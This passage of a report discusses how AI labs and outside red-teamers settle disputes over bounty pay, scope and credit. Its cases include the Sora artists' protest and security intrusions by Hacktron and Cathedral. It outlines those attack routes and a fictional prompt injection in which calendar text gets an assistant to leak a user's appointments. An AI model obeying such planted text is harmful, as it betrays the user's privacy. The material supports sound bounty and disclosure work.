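> If several people report the same flaw before the Lab fixes it, the Lab will credit each as an independent finder. If the Lab found the flaw first, it will show dated evidence of this to someone both sides trust and credit the Tester with an independent report.

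This leaves the lab free to pay only the first finder but prevents it from rejecting a report as a duplicate without proof.

> The Tester will name any earlier work and AI systems that contributed substantially. The Lab will repeat these credits when it publishes the finding.

Because of the word "substantially", testers don't have to list every blog post they have read. If the earlier work is confidential, the lab can credit its author without describing the work.

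> If users need to act or check for damage, the Lab will publish an advisory and seek a CVE where the rules allow, no matter who found the flaw.

This term would have required Anthropic to warn Claude Code users even though its own staff had found the flaw before Guan reported it.

> Before the Lab publishes a description of an assessment, it will let the Tester correct any errors. It will link to the Tester's own report if there is one.

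An assessor needs this protection more than someone who reports a single jailbreak, because a system card can make limited tests sound like a full audit, as METR found with GPT-4.

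## Settling disputes over pay, scope and attribution

A tester with a careful contract can still argue with the lab about what the work was worth, whether the rules allowed it, or who found the flaw first. Three such disputes became public between 2024 and 2026. In one, artists protested the terms on which OpenAI let them try an unreleased model. In the others, the security companies Hacktron and Cathedral broke into labs' own computer systems and disagreed with the labs about what the rules covered.

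### The Sora protest

In 2024 OpenAI gave several hundred artists free early access to Sora, its video generator. On November 26 some of them, calling themselves "PR Puppets", published a Hugging Face page that let anyone make videos with the unreleased model, along with an open letter.

In the letter, the artists wrote that OpenAI had invited them to be early testers, red-teamers and creative partners. They said hundreds of people had looked for bugs and given feedback without pay, for a company worth $150 billion. OpenAI planned to choose a few of them through a competition and screen their films, for what the artists considered minimal compensation. All the artists needed OpenAI's approval before sharing any video. They didn't object to AI in art, but they thought the programme was mostly publicity and called it "art washing".

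OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary, with no obligation to give feedback or use the tool. It said the artists had helped it decide which features and safeguards to build, and that it would keep supporting artists through grants and events. It shut off the page after about three hours and suspended early access for everyone, including artists who had not joined the protest. Sora went on sale two weeks later. There is no public sign that OpenAI paid the protesters.

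Both accounts can be true. The artists tested Sora voluntarily, but OpenAI had paid most of its GPT-4 red-teamers about $100 an hour, so someone invited as a red-teamer could reasonably expect a fee. Paying 300 artists for ten hours each at that rate would have cost $300,000. The approval rule is easier to defend, since an unfinished video model can produce harmful clips. But the rule also let OpenAI hold back videos that made Sora look bad, which matters a great deal to an artist who suspects they were invited for publicity.

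OpenAI could have avoided most of this dispute by saying in the invitation whether it was offering a free preview with no duties or paid testing. Artists could then have turned it down.

### Hacktron's $6,500

In *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), published in September, Hacktron's researchers describe a break-in they carried out on July 25. They first got into OpenAI's help forum, which another company, Discourse, hosts, and reported this within a few hours through Bugcrowd, which runs OpenAI's bounties. Later that day they used a weakness in OpenAI's sign-in system to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts, which gave them access to OpenAI's internal code.

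To prove it without reading anything sensitive, they used an employee's coding agent to propose one harmless change to the code, then stopped and added the evidence to their report. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first submission. Discourse, which received a separate report, had a fix ready in two days and published a warning to its other customers the next day.

OpenAI paid $6,500 on September 1. It added that its bounty explicitly excluded testing against the forum and that the award was for the weakness on OpenAI's side, "not the actions against Discourse". Hacktron thanked OpenAI for its attention to detail and quick work, so the disagreement was mild. Still, $6,500 looks small for flaws that had put at risk the account of anyone who logged into the forum.

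Hacktron's $6,500 award was generous for OpenAI's security bounty. In the spring, DIGIT put the programme's average payment over the previous three months at about $591, roughly an eleventh as much. At $100 an hour, the award would cover 65 hours of work, or about 22 for each of the three researchers. The attack took less than 72 hours from the first discovery, but the team had been studying AI companies for months. In its comment, OpenAI explained which part of the work it was paying for, but not how it arrived at the amount or whether the forum's exclusion reduced it.

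In November OpenAI raised its security rewards. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The limit for exceptional flaws stayed at $100,000, though bonuses for a good report and for loyalty to the programme can bring the total to $172,000. Pogorelec writes that OpenAI wants to encourage independent researchers and doesn't mention Hacktron, so there is no evidence that the July break-in led to the increase.

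Hacktron probably gained nothing from it either. OpenAI promised to make up the difference on bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days, but it had paid Hacktron about two months earlier.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral is a security startup founded by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. In October 2026 it told Anthropic that its AI agents had found a way into the lab's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents had entered through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, lists meeting records, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models among the data the agents reached.

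Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems. The intrusion exposed some customer and partner contact details, but no conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) includes Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had first spent days attacking the lab's own software without success. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it ended the access the same day.

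The two companies disagreed about how serious this was. In its draft report, Cathedral described it as a wake-up call for American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary office software had endangered one of the most advanced among them. Anthropic thought Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, and accused it of breaking the programme's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, as good practice requires.

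It isn't clear what kind of programme this was. 凤凰网 calls it a bug bounty, while Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, calls it a vulnerability disclosure programme, which need not pay anything. Neither source mentions a reward.

Anthropic's disclosure policy of February 2025 excludes systems that a third party owns, operates or controls, "even where under an Anthropic domain", and the company's HackerOne programme page has the same exclusion. The policy also requires researchers to avoid deliberately opening communications or data, to keep none of it and to report any they have seen. If these rules applied to Cathedral, it had to avoid deliberate access altogether, not just keep access to a minimum. But nobody has published the exact terms that covered the test.

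Both companies had reasons to present the facts as they did. Cathedral sells AI security tools and had recently signed contracts with three federal agencies. Anthropic had clashed with the same government earlier in the year, and officials were passing Cathedral's report around. The closest thing to an outside opinion came from Alex Stamos, the security chief of the software company Cognition, who read the draft at the Post's invitation. Stamos thought that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His opinion supports Cathedral's view of how serious the problem was, though he was reading Cathedral's own document, and it doesn't settle whether Cathedral followed the rules.

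Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed their fixes. The companies have announced no agreement about the rest. On November 2, a week after the story broke, OpenAI said that Cathedral's researchers would work alongside its staff, using its models to test its defences. That might reassure testers who fear being shunned after a public quarrel with a lab, but Cathedral had $160 million in funding and federal clients. A student accused of breaking the rules would be in a much weaker position.

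### Why break-ins are relevant to model testing

Hacktron and Cathedral attacked company systems rather than trying to make a model misbehave. Their disputes still matter to red-teamers because similar rules often cover both kinds of work. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's safety bounty, which covers hijacked agents, also runs on Bugcrowd and follows the security bounty's rules with some additions. In both programmes, the lab writes the scope, grades the report and pays the reward.

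Disputes over third-party software may be even more common with agents. An assistant that reads email, checks a calendar and opens files depends on several companies' products, and a harmful message can arrive through any of them. If the rules exclude other companies' services, a tester who uses a calendar entry to attack the assistant can't be sure whether the lab will treat the result as a flaw in its model or in the calendar software. OpenAI's safety bounty partly addresses this problem by accepting flaws in connectors, the links between its agents and outside services, when someone could abuse them to cause material harm.

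The severity of a flaw is harder to agree on in a model than in a network. Hacktron's proposed code change immediately showed that it had reached OpenAI's code, which OpenAI could hardly dispute. Someone who gets a model to reveal half of a dangerous recipe has no such proof of how serious the flaw is. A lab that adopts security rules for its model bounty therefore also needs a better way to resolve disagreements about severity.

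### What the disputes were about

The table sorts these cases, along with some from earlier sections, by cause. Several cases have more than one.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Unclear scope | The Sora artists' duties; attacks by Hacktron and Cathedral that began in another company's software; Anthropic's rejection of hired experts' results because they had used other models |
| Grading by the payer | Hacktron's $6,500; Cathedral's view of its findings against Anthropic's; the $100 that Aonan Guan received for a flaw Anthropic rated critical |
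| Late rule changes | OpenAI's November rewards, with back pay for 30 days |
| Secrecy | OpenAI's control over what the Sora artists could share; Pliny's claim about Fable 5, which readers couldn't check |
| Competing claims | Guan's second report on Claude Code, which Anthropic said its own staff had anticipated |

Unclear scope is the easiest cause of disputes to remove. OpenAI says it had explicitly excluded the forum, and there is no reason to doubt this. But excluding the forum doesn't make clear how the lab will treat an attack that starts there and ends in an employee's account. The lab could add that it pays for the part of an attack that affects its own systems, and that testers must stop and ask before going through a supplier's systems. OpenAI's payment to Hacktron roughly followed the first of these rules.

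When a lab both pays testers and grades their work, disputes can arise even if the lab is honest, because testers who can't see the rubric, as in the first Constitutional Classifiers test, tend to suspect that the grading is unfair. OpenAI's biology bounty pays for partial success at the company's discretion, so someone who gets four answers out of five can't predict whether they will receive thousands of dollars or nothing.

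None of these cases involves a lab cutting a reward after a tester had found the flaw. Increases can also cause problems, because testers who expect a rise next month may keep a flaw to themselves until then, leaving users exposed. OpenAI's back pay reduces that temptation, and so does its promise to apply the new ranges to reports still waiting for a decision. But both depend on when OpenAI paid, so a tester whose report waited until November could earn more than one whose report OpenAI settled in September. A rule based on the date of the report would be fairer.

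Secrecy affects both the disputes and the evidence about them. The artists went public anyway, Hacktron and Cathedral had companies behind them, and Guan was free to talk to reporters. Testers in the biology bounties have signed NDAs, so the lack of public disputes there may mean that they are satisfied, or only that they are honoring those agreements.

### Ways to settle them

The costs below are rough estimates at $100 an hour for the lab's staff and $150 for an outside expert.

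| Remedy | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published reward table | A few days' work, plus updates | The lab still decides which row a flaw belongs in |
| Reasons for each rejection | About $8 a report | Staff may fall back on stock phrases |
| Appeal to a second person at the lab | About $200 an appeal | Both reviewers have the same employer |
| Independent grader | About $1,200 a case | Few people are qualified, and someone has to pay them |
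| Mediation | About $600 for half a day | The mediator can't impose a result |

A reward table with worked examples would have shown Hacktron in advance what OpenAI thought a stolen employee account was worth. But such tables go out of date quickly, and a new kind of flaw may not fit any row.

Even a busy programme can afford to give reasons for rejecting reports. If staff reject 980 reports a month and spend five minutes explaining each decision, the work takes about 82 hours and costs $8,200 at $100 an hour. They could use a standard sentence for obvious junk and save detailed explanations for reports they had reproduced. Reasons also shorten appeals, because the tester can answer a specific point instead of arguing about everything.

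An appeal inside the lab catches honest mistakes, such as a reviewer testing the wrong version, but does little if the lab grades low as a matter of policy. If one in 20 rejected testers appealed, the lab would spend $9,800 a month on 49 appeals. Charging a fee would reduce appeals but also exclude testers who can't afford it, so it seems better to require a full log of the tester's attempts, which people who invented a flaw usually can't supply.

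An independent grader, of the kind Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, is the strongest remedy for a disagreement about severity. The lab will usually have to pay the grader, but a flat fee and a list of graders that testers helped choose would limit the lab's influence.

Mediation suits disputes about conduct. A higher grade for their work would not have satisfied the Sora artists, who wanted different terms. Cathedral and Anthropic disagreed about what the agents had done inside Anthropic's systems, and a mediator with technical knowledge could compare the two companies' logs. Bounty companies such as HackerOne offer to mediate, but the lab is their customer. Transluce can take a dispute with OpenAI to a board committee, while an ordinary bounty hunter has no comparable option. A lawsuit over $6,500 is seldom worthwhile, especially against a lab whose terms give it sole discretion.

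### One report on appeal

A workable procedure needs only a few rules:

1. The lab sends a decision within 15 days, with all its reasons, and keeps the tested version available until the case ends.
2. The tester has 14 days to appeal and must say which reason is wrong.
3. An independent grader receives both sides' logs and the severity rubric. Any NDA must allow this.
4. The lab pays what the grader decides within 30 days, or publishes the fact that it refused.

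In a fictional example, a tester reports on March 1 that text hidden in a calendar invitation gets a lab's assistant to send a user's private appointments to a stranger. The attack worked in 11 of 20 attempts. The bounty pays up to $7,500 for hijacking an agent if the attack works at least half the time.

On March 12 the lab rejects the report because the calendar belongs to another company and because the attack worked in only eight of the lab's own 20 attempts. The tester appeals against both reasons on March 20.

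The grader first considers the calendar, which delivered the invitation correctly. The assistant was wrong to obey a stranger's text, so the lab is responsible for the flaw.

The success rate takes longer to settle. An attack that works exactly half the time will succeed eight times or fewer in about a quarter of 20-attempt tests, so the lab's result doesn't contradict the tester's. The grader runs the attack another 100 times on the same version and counts 52 successes. Including the earlier attempts, the total is 71 out of 140, or just under 51%, so the attack narrowly qualifies. With 45 successes instead of 52, the total would have been about 46% and the tester would have received nothing for almost the same flaw. A lab can avoid this by paying on a sliding scale.

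The grader then sets the reward at $5,000, because the attack exposed appointments but couldn't reach files or passwords. On April 5, after seeing the decision, the lab writes that its own staff had found the flaw in February. That may well be true, but the lab should have said so on March 12, so it still has to pay. If it can show a dated record, the public notice will credit the lab's staff as the first finders and the tester as an independent finder.

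The grader's eight hours cost the lab $1,200, bringing its total to $6,200. The tester waited five weeks for a decision. If the appeal had failed, the tester would at least have known that timing wasn't the problem, and could have made the attack more reliable before reporting it again.
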